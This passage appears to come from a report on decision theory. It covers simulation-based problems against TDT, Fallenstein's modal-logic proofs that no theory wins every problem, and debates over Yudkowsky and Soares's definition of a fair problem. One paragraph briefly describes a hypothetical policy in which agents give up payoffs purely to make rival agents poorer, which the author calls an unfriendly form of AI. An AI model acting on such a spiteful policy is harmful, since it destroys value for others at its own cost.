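Another commenter protested that Bob was looking for an excuse, because he and Alice run the same algorithm and a TDT agent is supposed to recognise this whatever the label on the code. Bob's defender answered that the same algorithm can give different outputs when the inputs differ. The simulated Alice sees code identical to her own, whereas Bob sees code that differs from his. The defender added that Alice and Bob would get $1,000,000 each if TDT ignored the labels, while taking account of them gives Bob $1,000 more and leaves Alice's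 payoff unchanged.

This reply narrows the original complaint, since most programs that follow TDT can now do as well as followers of CDT. But for any particular TDT program, there is still a version of Problem 1 in which the predictor simulates exactly that program, and in that version the program does worse than both followers of CDT and its own near-copies.

The reply may also lead to worse outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Followers of TDT cooperate with copies of themselves because their decisions must agree. If Bob can treat Alice's decision as separate from his own whenever their code differs, he may defect against her, and she may defect against him. One commenter feared a population of "CliqueBots", which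 cooperate only with their exact clones.

Bob's defender thought that TDT could avoid this. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each face a program identical to their own except for the name. If each summarises the situation as "the other player is identical to me apart from a comment", they have the same input, reach the same decision and cooperate. In Problem 1, the simulated Alice faces her own code and Bob does not, so no such summary is true for both.

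The defender only hoped that the programs would summarise their situations this way. Checking this would require an exact specification of TDT, and several commenters complained that nobody had supplied one. Another commenter thought it would be extremely hard, in general, to prove that two agents must give the same answer without first proving what each answer is.

On 25 May 2012, drnickbone published a follow-up post about such strategies. It shows that the predictor can block Bob's strategy by revealing less. If she says only that she picked the simulated program at random from all the programs that follow TDT, neither Alice nor Bob can rule out being the simulated agent. Both therefore take one box, and a follower of CDT again gets $1,000 more than they do. The predictor can also avoid mentioning TDT by picking from a mixed population of agents. Followers of TDT still take one box if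 they make up more than about a thousandth of that population.

The follow-up post also proposes a strategy for the ten boxes. Each program that follows TDT calculates a number, 1 or 2, from its own code and always takes the box with that number. If the simulated program's number is 1, boxes 2 to 10 tie at zero chance of being taken, and the money goes into box 2. If its number is 2, the money goes into box 1. A player who does not know which program the predictor simulated has an even chance of winning, whether she follows TDT or CDT.

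The predictor can defeat this strategy by simulating many TDT programs and finding the box that they are least likely to take as a group. Half of them take box 1 and half take box 2, so the money goes into box 3, where followers of other theories will look for it. Followers of TDT then do best to choose evenly among the ten boxes again, which returns them to a 10% chance of getting the money.

drnickbone also considered a more aggressive policy, on which followers of TDT take both boxes in Problem 1 simply to stop other theories from beating theirs. Everyone would then get $1,000. A follower of TDT would be giving up $999,000 to make a follower of CDT $1,000,000 poorer. drnickbone was unsure what to make of this policy, but thought that it sounded like a rather unfriendly form of AI.

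### Knowing that you are not the simulation

Some commenters thought Problem 1 was unfair because the players have different information. A follower of CDT or EDT can infer from the predictor's announcement that she is not the simulated agent. A follower of TDT cannot infer this, whatever she decides, because of the theory she follows. Another commenter agreed and concluded that Yudkowsky's definition did not capture this sort of unfairness.

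The information matters because a real follower of TDT who saw something missing from the simulation could take both boxes and get $1,001,000, as Bob does. The predictor prevents this by giving the real and simulated agents exactly the same evidence. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who works by simulation would do this to every player, including followers of CDT, but in Problem 1 she does it only to followers of TDT. This difference is a reason to consider Problem 1 less fair than Newcomb's problem, although a follower of TDT would gain nothing by ignoring her situation and taking both boxes.

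A truthful predictor may be unable to give the real and simulated agents the same evidence. She tells the real agent that she has already run a simulation. If she tells the simulated agent this too, either she is lying or there was an earlier simulation, and so on without end. One suggested remedy is to warn the listener first that he may be a simulation. She does not need an endless series of simulations, because the simulation can stop as soon as the agent has chosen, so she never has to decide what the simulated boxes contain.

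For the same reason, the simulated agent need not receive any money. One commenter argued that TDT wins Problem 1 because the real and simulated agents get $1,000,000 each, and $2,000,000 is more than a CDT agent gets. That would be a good reply if the predictor paid simulated agents and the real agent cared about their winnings, but the critic can specify that the predictor pays only the real agent.

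drnickbone also asked whether a follower of TDT who expected to face Problem 1 would want to turn herself into a follower of CDT beforehand. This would be awkward, because TDT's supporters claim that its followers never need to change themselves in this way. A commenter answered that the simulated agent would make the same change, take both boxes and leave the real agent with $1,000. This is right if the simulation includes the earlier opportunity to change. If it begins only when the agent enters the room, her earlier change cannot affect its result, and by making the change she gains $1,000.

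Many readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* concluded that anyone can defeat a theory by building a problem around it. Some wanted to classify such problems as unfair, and Yudkowsky and Soares later discussed copies in a footnote to their own definition of fairness. But a ban on simulating a named theory would be hard to apply, because a predictor might run a computation that is equivalent to TDT but not labelled as TDT.

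One commenter generalised Problem 2 to any theory X. The predictor simulates followers of X and puts the money in whichever of the ten boxes they are least likely to take. Followers of X therefore win at most 10% of the time, while a follower of another theory who has enough computing power can simulate them too and find the money. Someone could amend X to handle this problem, but the amended theory would have a similar problem of its own. The commenter therefore suspected that no decision theory could be the best. Others on the forum made this claim precise and proved it in 2014 and 2015.

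## Proofs that no theory does best on every problem, 2014 to 2015

Let T be any definite procedure for making decisions. An agent must press one of two buttons, left or right. Before she arrives, a designer works out which button T selects in this problem. He wires that button to pay $1,000 and the other to pay $1,000,000. An agent who follows T therefore gets $1,000. If T selects left, someone who always presses right without thinking gets $1,000,000.

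The designer wires the buttons the same way no matter who is pressing or why, because which button T picks is a fixed fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. Everyone who presses the right-hand button therefore gets the same amount. Changing T would not help, because if T picked the right-hand button, the designer would have put the prize on the left. If T chooses at random, the designer can put the prize on whichever button T is less likely to press, as drnickbone's predictor does with the ten boxes, so T wins at most half the time.

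Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credited this idea to drnickbone and turned it into a theorem. This required exact definitions of "decision theory" and "decision problem", and a proof that a problem can depend on T's answer to that same problem without being circular.

### Agents that reason by proof

In Fallenstein's framework, the agent and its environment are both computer programs. The environment can run the agent's program to determine what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, it runs the program once to determine whether to fill box B and again to calculate the payoff. The agent can't also run the environment, because the two programs would keep calling each other forever, so it has to reason about the environment by searching for proofs.

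Provability logic is a tool for describing such reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it grew out of Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Löb's theorem of 1953. It adds the symbol □ to ordinary logic, where □X means that X is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A statement can be true without being provable in PA. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, "PA is consistent" is such a statement.

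Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already used provability logic to study programs that read each other's source code. Their programs can cooperate without having identical code, unlike the "CliqueBots" that drnickbone's commenters feared, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, then applied the logic to updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that looks for the best overall strategy and follows it. This version became known as modal UDT.

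The logic can also handle self-reference, as Fallenstein explains in *A primer on provability logic*. If a description of a statement refers to the statement itself only inside boxes, then some statement fits the description, and any two statements that fit it are provably equivalent. Logicians call such a statement a fixed point. For example, the fixed point of "this statement is not provable in PA" is equivalent to "PA is consistent".

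With two buttons and two outcomes, let *a* stand for "the agent presses left" and *g* for "the outcome is good". If *a* is false, the agent presses right. Fallenstein's definitions then come to the following:

- A **modal decision problem** is a formula P(*a*) that determines whether the outcome is good, given what the agent does.
- A **modal decision theory** is a formula T(*g*) that determines whether the agent presses left. It may mention *g* only inside boxes, because the agent learns about its surroundings only through proofs.
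- A problem is **provably extensional** if one can prove, for any two agents *a* and *b*, that if *a* and *b* are equivalent then P(*a*) and P(*b*) are equivalent. In other words, agents who press the same button provably get the same outcome.

The restriction on T guarantees that every theory has exactly one answer to every problem, up to provable equivalence. With more buttons or outcomes, each single formula becomes a list of formulas. It must be provable that exactly one formula in each list is true, but it need not be provable which one.

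Extensionality is Fallenstein's version of fairness. A problem is extensional if it mentions the agent's action only outside modal boxes. Newcomb's problem qualifies when the predictor runs the agent's own program, since every one-boxer then gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,000. The problem in which the predictor simulates a follower of TDT also qualifies if one can write TDT as a modal theory, because the simulated choice is then a fixed fact. This supports drnickbone's claim that the problem is fair, but only in a sense that ignores how the contents of box B depend on TDT's output.

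A problem that rewards agents only for *provably* pressing left may fail the test. For example, one agent might always press left, while another presses left if PA is consistent and right otherwise. Both in fact press left, but there is no proof in PA that the second agent does, so that agent gets nothing.

### The theorem

Fallenstein proved that for every modal decision theory with at least two actions and two outcomes, there is a provably extensional problem on which the theory misses the best outcome while another modal theory gets it. Fallenstein calls this the theory's "evil" problem. With two buttons and two outcomes, the proof runs as follows:

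1. Let *b* stand for T's answer, so that *b* is true if T presses left. The problem should reward an agent whose action differs from T's. The outcome should therefore be good when "*a* and *b* are equivalent" is false.
2. When T itself is playing, *a* is the same as *b*. The problem T faces is then "not (*b* is equivalent to *b*)", and T's answer must satisfy the condition that *b* is equivalent to T(not (*b* is equivalent to *b*)).
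3. This condition defines *b* partly in terms of itself. But T uses its input only inside boxes, so *b* appears on the right-hand side only inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem therefore supplies a definite statement B that meets the condition.
4. Define P(*a*) as "not (*a* is equivalent to B)". By step 3, B is equivalent to T(P(B)), which is what it means for B to be T's answer to P.
5. T's outcome is P(B), or "not (B is equivalent to B)". This is false, so T gets the bad outcome.
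6. If B is true, T presses left, and the rule "always press right" gets the good outcome. If B is false, "always press left" gets it.
7. P mentions *a* only outside any box, so it is provably extensional.

With more than two outcomes, the problem gives T the second-best outcome and gives the best one to any agent that acts differently.

Modal UDT makes a good test case because its rule is simple. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, tries the actions in order, searching for a proof in PA that if it takes that action, it gets that outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or the first action on its list if there is no proof for any outcome. No ordinary computer could run the algorithm exactly as described, because that requires determining when no proof exists.

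Modal UDT provably gets the bad outcome on its own evil problem, whatever it does. It first looks for a proof that pressing left brings the good outcome. Since the good outcome is impossible for it, any such proof would also yield a proof that it does not press left. But if it found such a proof, it would press left, and PA would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and for the same reason none exists for pressing right. It then looks for a proof that pressing left brings the bad outcome and easily finds one. It therefore presses left, although the problem assigns the good outcome to pressing right.

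### Versions that do best

Fallenstein also proved that, for every provably extensional problem, some version of modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get. This version differs from the basic one only in having an extra true axiom to use in its proofs.

Every provably extensional problem has a true table showing which action brings which outcome, and the extra axiom can state that table. Modal UDT can then prove that the best action brings the best outcome. It could go wrong only if it first found a proof that another action brings something even better. It would then take that action and, because everything provable from true axioms is true, get an outcome better than the best one available, which is impossible.

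Putting the table into the axioms nearly gives the agent the answers. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the prisoner's dilemma paper, suggested a stronger result, which Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal theory if modal UDT's axioms are true and strong enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. Extensionality lets modal UDT prove that taking the rival's action would bring the same outcome. It therefore either takes that action or stops earlier in its search, at an outcome at least as good.

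A comment under the same post reports a further simplification by Fallenstein and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, which removes the need for axioms written for a particular problem. Their method adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, then the axiom that this larger system is consistent, and so on. For any provably extensional modal problem, modal UDT does best once enough of these axioms have been added. The number needed depends on the problem, and no single number is enough for all of them.

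These results are compatible with the theorem about evil problems because they fix the problem before the version of modal UDT. A designer who knows the version can build a problem that it fails, but once the problem is fixed, someone can add an axiom to get a version that does best on it. That version is a different program from the one the designer targeted, so its action can differ from the one the problem penalises.

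In the two-button example, the basic version presses left on its evil problem, but PA cannot prove that it does. If it could, the basic version could use that proof to prove "if I press right, I get the good outcome", since anything follows from a false assumption. It would then press right, and the proof that it presses left would be wrong. A second version of modal UDT that has "the basic version presses left" as an axiom can prove that the prize is on the right, so it presses right and gets the prize.

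The second version also has an evil problem, and by the same reasoning as before, it presses left there and loses. Pressing left loses and pressing right wins in both evil problems, so they are identical when written out as tables. The second version can prove this about the basic version's problem but not about its own. A rule that always presses right wins both without proving anything, but it loses every problem in which the prize is on the left. Basic modal UDT wins the simplest of those at once.

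### Whether losing to another program matters

One commenter on Fallenstein's theorem thought that problems of this kind rely on a computational trick, in which a follower of CDT beats a follower of UDT by working out what UDT recommends and then doing something else. To do this, the follower of CDT has to think for longer. If somebody told the follower of UDT what the follower of CDT had decided, the follower of UDT could do just as well. On this view, the follower of CDT wins because of her extra knowledge rather than greater wisdom.

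That fairly describes a rival who works out T's answer, and it fits Christiano's result, in which modal UDT needs only enough information about the rival to match it. It doesn't describe the agent who always presses right, who knows nothing about T and happens to follow a rule that suits this problem. That agent's success is therefore even weaker evidence that its rule is a good one.

Fallenstein also distinguished between asking what would happen if a different agent took this agent's place and asking what would have happened if this agent had chosen differently. On its evil problem, T does badly by the first test, because a different agent would have won. But if T had chosen differently, the prize would have been on the other button and T would still have lost. A follower of FDT can therefore say that no output of her procedure would have won.

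This defence needs a sound method for reasoning about what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents such "logical counterfactuals" as a promising but unfinished area of research. Modal UDT has a definite method, which is to check what is provable on the assumption that it takes each action, but Fallenstein found a problem in which this method gives a strange answer.

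In that problem, pressing right always brings a middling outcome. Pressing left brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not press left, in which case pressing left brings the worst. An agent that always presses left gets the best outcome. Modal UDT presses right, because it can prove that if it pressed left, PA would prove that it did not, and it concludes that pressing left brings the worst outcome. This conclusion causes no apparent inconsistency, because modal UDT never presses left and so never tests it.

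Fallenstein thought this more worrying than the evil problems. An agent using modal UDT appears to know exactly what each button would lead to, and it chooses correctly by its own method, yet pressing left seems better. The earlier guarantee does not cover this problem because the agent's action appears inside a box in the problem's definition.

### Problems that depend on what is provable

Patrick LaVictoire, another author of the prisoner's dilemma paper, worked out with Herreshoff how little of the guarantee holds in problems of this kind. His post describes two problems, called Prove Left and Prove Right in this report.

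| | The outcome is good exactly when | A rule that wins |
|---|---|---|
| Prove Left | It is provable in PA that the agent presses left | Always press left |
| Prove Right | It is provable in PA that the agent presses right | Always press right |

Each problem is easy to win on its own, but LaVictoire proved that no modal decision theory wins both, even with extra axioms. The proof begins with the case where PA is inconsistent. Every statement would then be provable in PA. A modal theory's choice depends on its surroundings only through what is provable, so the theory would press the same button in both problems. It is provable in PA that if PA is inconsistent, the theory presses the same button in both.

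Now suppose that some modal theory wins both problems. Then PA proves that the theory presses left in Prove Left and right in Prove Right, so PA proves that it presses different buttons. With the conditional claim, this gives a proof in PA that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, such a proof exists only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so no modal theory wins both problems.

The result depends on the predictor using the same proof system as the definition of a modal theory. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* pointed out that the argument fails if the predictor's system has additional consistency axioms. An agent can then win both problems by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter believed, without giving a full proof, that with N actions and one such problem for each, a single theory can win them all exactly when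 the predictor's system adds at least N − 1 successive consistency axioms.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a stronger predictor does not remove every difficulty. It considers a version of modal UDT that moves to a stronger proof system each time a proof search fails. LaVictoire had conjectured that a predictor using a sufficiently strong system would always predict this agent correctly, and that the agent would then choose the best action. The post gives a counterexample to each half of the conjecture. In one, the agent gets 5 when an agent that always took the other action would get 10.

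LaVictoire's proof also applies less to ordinary programs than to modal theories. A programmer could write an agent that reads the problem's description, presses left if the text matches Prove Left, and right if it matches Prove Right. PA can prove what such a simple program does, so the program would win both. It is not a modal theory, because its choice depends on the wording of the problem and not only on what is provable about the outcome.

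The argument about evil problems works against any program that always gives the same answer to the same problem, provided the program eventually stops and the problem's designer can run it to the end. Any such program has an evil problem, whether it follows FDT or CDT. Finding one payoff table on which a follower of FDT loses to another agent therefore does not yet show a fault specific to FDT.

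The theorem is harder to apply to people. A designer would need a procedure that determines what a given person does, and that the person could not depart from by tossing a coin or noticing something the designer left out. Unlike people, modal agents also have unlimited time to search for proofs and do not weigh probabilities. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had earlier proved a version of the optimality result for UDT with a limit on the length of proofs, which is closer to what a computer can do.

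The theorems do not imply that all theories are equally good. They prove that each theory has a bad problem, but not how many such problems there are or how often anyone would face one. "Always press right" and modal UDT both have evil problems, but "always press right" fails whenever the prize is plainly on the left, while modal UDT fails its evil problem because it cannot prove which button has the prize.

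## The definition of a fair problem in the 2017 paper on functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best on every problem. In Section 9, they discuss the complaint by Gibbard and Harper and by Lewis that Newcomb's problem punishes rational people, and they concede that anyone can also design a problem in which followers of FDT do badly. In one of their examples, a mind reader gives an agent $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In another, she gives the money only to followers of EDT. Followers of FDT, who would take only one box in Newcomb's problem, get nothing in either example.

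Yudkowsky and Soares think we learn little about a decision theory from its losses in unfair problems. Elsewhere in the paper, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice. A follower of CDT sensibly takes the $100. Followers of CDT would do badly in a second game that punished everyone who took the $100 in the first, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not count this against CDT.

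Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT when the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends "only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They call problems that meet both conditions "fair problems", but say that this definition is informal and that fairness still needs a satisfactory formal one. They report that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, though they don't prove that none exists. In their conclusion, they say slightly more weakly that they know of no fair problem in which FDT "systematically" achieves less.

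### What the two conditions require

To have accurate beliefs, the agent needs to know how the problem works and assign the right probabilities to everything else. Accurate beliefs cannot require complete knowledge, because in Newcomb's problem the agent does not know whether box B is full, and a one-boxer finds it empty 1% of the time. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds that she should know in advance which simulations of her may exist, although she may not be able to tell whether she is one of them.

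This condition prevents an agent's false beliefs from counting against her theory, which only determines what she should do given her beliefs. A commenter under the same post objected, asking why an AI should assume that its beliefs about the problems it may face are accurate. He saw little point in a theory that works only on that assumption.

The condition about behaviour also needs interpretation. Taken literally, "only" would exclude chance, and Newcomb's problem would fail the condition because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. The smoking lesion problem would also fail, because the agent's health depends on a lesion and not on anything she does. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares use that problem to show that FDT does better than EDT, so they must treat the lesion as bad luck that is equally common among followers of every theory.

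"Behaviour" must also include what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmailer who has written a program that would publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay when the letter arrives, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and blackmails them. Suppose she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that someone who would refuse will pay. An agent disposed to refuse then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and an agent disposed to pay always loses $1,000. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand. She would pay if the chance of error were above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and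 Soares say that she pays at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11%.)

Most agents who would refuse never receive a letter, so their good result depends on how they would have responded to one. The definition in an earlier draft of the paper, which Schwarz (2018) quotes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explicitly refers to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". The published definition is shorter, but the blackmail case still requires reading it to include counterfactual behaviour.

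### Sorting the ways of making one-boxing costly

With these readings, the two conditions separate the penalties that a critic might attach to one-boxing.

| Penalty | Example | Are the agent's beliefs accurate? | Does the outcome depend only on her behaviour in this problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced penalty for the act | The predictor warns that she will kill one-boxers | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden penalty | The organisers secretly plan to murder all millionaires | No | Yes |
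| Penalty for the theory | A mind reader pays only followers of EDT | Yes | No |
| Penalty for a choice in another problem | A mind reader pays only people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem | Yes | No |
| Penalty for matching a copy | The organiser punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular follower of FDT | Yes | Disputed |

Only the announced penalty clearly leaves the problem fair, and it does not harm FDT, because agents who follow FDT respond by taking both boxes. MacAskill's Bomb, in which the predictor has made a very rare mistake, also seems to meet both conditions, so a defender of FDT cannot dismiss it as unfair.

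The argument for excluding problems that penalise an agent for her decision theory is that no available act would have helped her. If a predictor scanned an agent's brain, found that he followed CDT and punished him for it, Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that he had been treated unfairly. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds an argument from symmetry. For every predictor who gives $1,000,000 only to followers of CDT, one can imagine another who gives it only to followers of FDT. If the two are equally likely, their effects on each theory's total winnings cancel out, and only the fair problems affect the comparison.

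The argument depends on the assumption that they are equally likely. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. In that world, he would hope that his child adopted any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares can grant this, because the example is about which theory is safe to hold, while they are asking which theory is better for making decisions. But they also recommend FDT as the theory one would want a beloved daughter to adopt, and that recommendation depends on how other people treat its followers.

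Calling a problem unfair because it penalises a choice in another problem needs a different defence, since the agent could have avoided the penalty by choosing differently in that other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a designer can use the same method to punish any choice, including taking $100 instead of $1. Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge imposes this kind of penalty.

### The copy of Fiona

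In the paper's examples, Fiona follows FDT, Carl follows CDT and Eve follows EDT. In a footnote to their definition, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine somebody who owns a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, but Carl and Eve might win.

The game is troublesome because it appears to meet both conditions. Every player can know the rules, and the organiser looks only at what each player does, so Carl gets the same punishment as Fiona if he takes the same action. The game is therefore extensional, which makes it fair by Fallenstein's formal test. FDT would then lose on a fair problem, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares hope.

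They respond that the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with Carl's result in a different game, where the organiser punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl. Carl always loses that game, so the comparison favours neither of them. But they admit that they have no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another, and they are not sure an equivalent always exists.

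The simulation problems from 2012 show how much this step can change the result. In drnickbone's first problem, a one-boxer gets $1,000 less than a follower of CDT when the predictor has simulated the one-boxer's theory. In the proposed comparison, the predictor simulates each player's own theory instead. The one-boxer still gets $1,000,000, but the follower of CDT gets only $1,000, so the one-boxer goes from $1,000 behind to $999,000 ahead. The comparison gives no answer in the problem with ten boxes, because there is no stable result when the predictor simulates a follower of CDT.

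Replacing the simulated theory with the player's own also makes the first of these problems very similar to Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT who thinks Newcomb's problem is rigged against him has no reason to accept this as the correct comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares rely here on an intuition about which problems are equivalent that their opponents may not share.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

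Another boundary case, Agent Simulates Predictor, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot fully simulate the agent and has to reason about the agent in general terms. The agent, who follows UDT, can fully simulate the predictor and so work out the forecast before choosing. The oldest post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page dates from about 2010, so followers of these theories knew about the difficulty well before 2017.

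After calculating the forecast, the agent treats it as fixed. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, so she takes both. The predictor knows that she will reason like this and leaves box B empty. A much simpler agent, who cannot simulate anybody and always takes one box, gets $1,000,000, so the first agent's extra computing power has cost her $999,000.

The person who asked on a forum whether this problem is fair doubted that it was. Yudkowsky and Soares call Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor cares only about which decision the agent makes, not how she makes it. In the problem discussed on the forum, the agent's method does matter, because the predictor may misjudge an agent who is too complicated for the predictor to understand.

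Whether the problem is fair seems to depend on how the predictor treats a complicated agent who would take only one box. If she can still predict that this agent will one-box, then a complicated agent who two-boxes could have had the million by deciding differently, and the problem looks fair. If she leaves box B empty for anyone too complicated for her to predict, a complicated one-boxer gets nothing while a simple one-boxer gets $1,000,000. The payoff then depends on the agent's complexity as well as their behaviour, so the problem fails the definition.

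Participants in the discussion proposed several other tests. One participant had defined three classes of fair problem for UDT, which turned out to be basically equivalent, and this problem did not fit any of them. Another suggested repeating the problem many times with a predictor who learns from earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy, whatever program produced it, so only the policy would matter and the problem would look fair.

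Another participant thought the search for a definition was a mistake. He regarded Agent Simulates Predictor as a simplified version of bargaining. In his example, a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person knows that the agent can predict him, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9. He argued that a theory that handles this problem badly has a real weakness, whether or not the problem is called unfair. He wanted a theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems agents will actually face.

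His opponent suspected that a theory that did well here would have to do badly elsewhere. He replied that an agent could first identify the kind of problem she faced and then apply whichever theory suits it. This works only if the predictor responds to her final choice. If it responds to her ability to switch theories, the switching itself may make her lose.

jaek (2019), in *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, would draw the line much more tightly. He doubts that a problem is fair if anyone else in it has a copy of the agent or access to her source code. This would exclude Agent Simulates Predictor, the game with Fiona's copy, and Newcomb's problem itself whenever the predictor works by detailed simulation. A commenter replied that the label matters only because no theory can win everywhere. Calling a problem unfair amounts to deciding to accept losses there, which is a good trade if the problem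 never comes up.

### Whether the definition assumes that FDT is right

Schwarz refereed the earlier draft for a philosophy journal, and his report contains the most direct criticism of the definition. He asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT, and followers of EDT will consider this the right standard. A follower of CDT will reply that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends not only on what the agent does but also on what is in box B, which the agent cannot control. On that reading, Newcomb's problem is not fair. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but he considers it "tailored to FDT".

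A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that the most useful option is the one with the best effects, so a predictor who leaves box B empty for two-boxers is punishing people for choosing the most useful option. The predictor does punish people for taking both boxes, but whatever their reasons. Someone who takes both boxes because she likes the colour of box A also gets $1,000, and a follower of CDT who has bound himself in advance to take one box gets the million.

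The same commenter gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example of an uncontroversially fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version in which the agent plays against a psychological twin. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each, while FDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. The commenter must therefore either accept that Newcomb's problem is fair or restrict his example to players who are not twins.

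A causal definition of fairness would not show that CDT is the better theory either. It would exclude the problems that best support FDT, but like Wells's condition of equal opportunity, it would mostly leave problems in which followers of CDT and FDT do equally well.

According to a commenter under *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, Joyce, who wrote the dialogue between Irene and Rachel, also considers Newcomb's problem unfair. His reason is that followers of EDT and CDT face different options, and Lewis excused the two-boxers on the same ground. On this view, the predictor is much like the mind reader who pays people for their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent may have no control over which decision procedure she has, but it is much stranger to claim that she has no control over what she does. Anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

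Joyce could reply that the agent's choice comes too late to affect her options. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate a similar objection, that FDT rewards a delusion of controlling mathematical facts and past events, and that its success in problems they picked by hand may not carry over to others. They point out that a follower of CDT whose behaviour is determined can also take only one action, yet she compares several. They argue that if the follower of CDT may imagine acting differently, Fiona may imagine her procedure giving a different output. Schwarz thinks the two cases differ, because a follower of CDT who imagines taking one box imagines an ordinary possible situation in which her procedure outputs "one box", and she need not suppose a mathematical impossibility.

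Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who defends CDT, extends the charge to the whole idea of comparing winnings in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He describes a box that contains a million only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. If FDT's defenders call that unfair, he replies that Newcomb's problem also ties the agent's money to her judgment in a decision problem. They can narrow their claim to say that FDT gets the most utility of the sort that depends on the agent's decision algorithm. But a follower of CDT can then say that CDT gets the most utility causally, and a follower of EDT can say that EDT gets the most evidentially. Since each theory wins by its own measure, comparing winnings doesn't show which theory is right.

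His two boxes differ because in Newcomb's problem the agent's current judgment determines the money. His point about measures is stronger, and MacAskill had made it seven years earlier. MacAskill also found that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures of success without distinguishing them, including the average result of facing a problem repeatedly, how much a theory's followers achieve in practice, and what the agent would have received in other possible worlds.

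In another comment under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reader replies that nearly everyone agrees about which outcomes are better. People would rather have more money and not die in a desert. The reader finds it confusing to be told that an algorithm is better when it leads to the outcome nobody wants.

This reply answers part of the charge. Causal and evidential expected utility are ways of evaluating an option before choosing it. After the game, anyone can count the dollars without using a decision theory, and followers of CDT agree that one-boxers have more of them. Counting can also correct a mistaken claim about who wins. Bentham's Bulldog says that followers of EDT are healthier on average in the smoking lesion problem because they smoke less. But if the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory, followers of EDT get cancer as often as everyone else and also miss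 the $1,000 benefit of smoking. They would be healthier only if fewer of them had the lesion.

The definition of a fair problem does not specify which agents' outcomes to compare. In response to the claim that FDT always wins or ties on outcomes, a commenter asked whether these were the outcomes of an individual situation or of the general use of an algorithm. In the blackmail case, the two have different winners. Among all the agents whom the blackmailer considers, those who would refuse lose $900 on average and those who would pay lose $1,000. Among the agents who have received a letter, those who refuse lose $1,000,000 and those who pay lose $1,000. Everyone can agree on these four figures and still disagree about which pair to compare.

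Abram Demski, a researcher who defends UDT, proposed in his replies to MacAskill that an agent's policy should be evaluated by its expected utility, using the probabilities that hold before the agent learns anything about her situation. He added that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. Under his proposal, the relevant figures in the blackmail case would be $900 and $1,000.

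MacAskill objected that such a rule would have us ignore what we learn. In his example, someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. He argued that avocado is still the better choice by her original probabilities. Demski answered that the rule evaluates policies, and that even by the original probabilities, the policy of eating whichever sandwich one turns out to like has a higher expected value than always eating avocado. His rule agrees with CDT in ordinary cases like this one, but they disagree when somebody has predicted what the agent would do with the information, as the blackmailer has. In those cases Demski's measure is precise and defined without reference to FDT, but a follower of CDT who already has the letter will ask why she should use probabilities from before it arrived.

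## The Bomb case, where the recommended choice burns the agent to death

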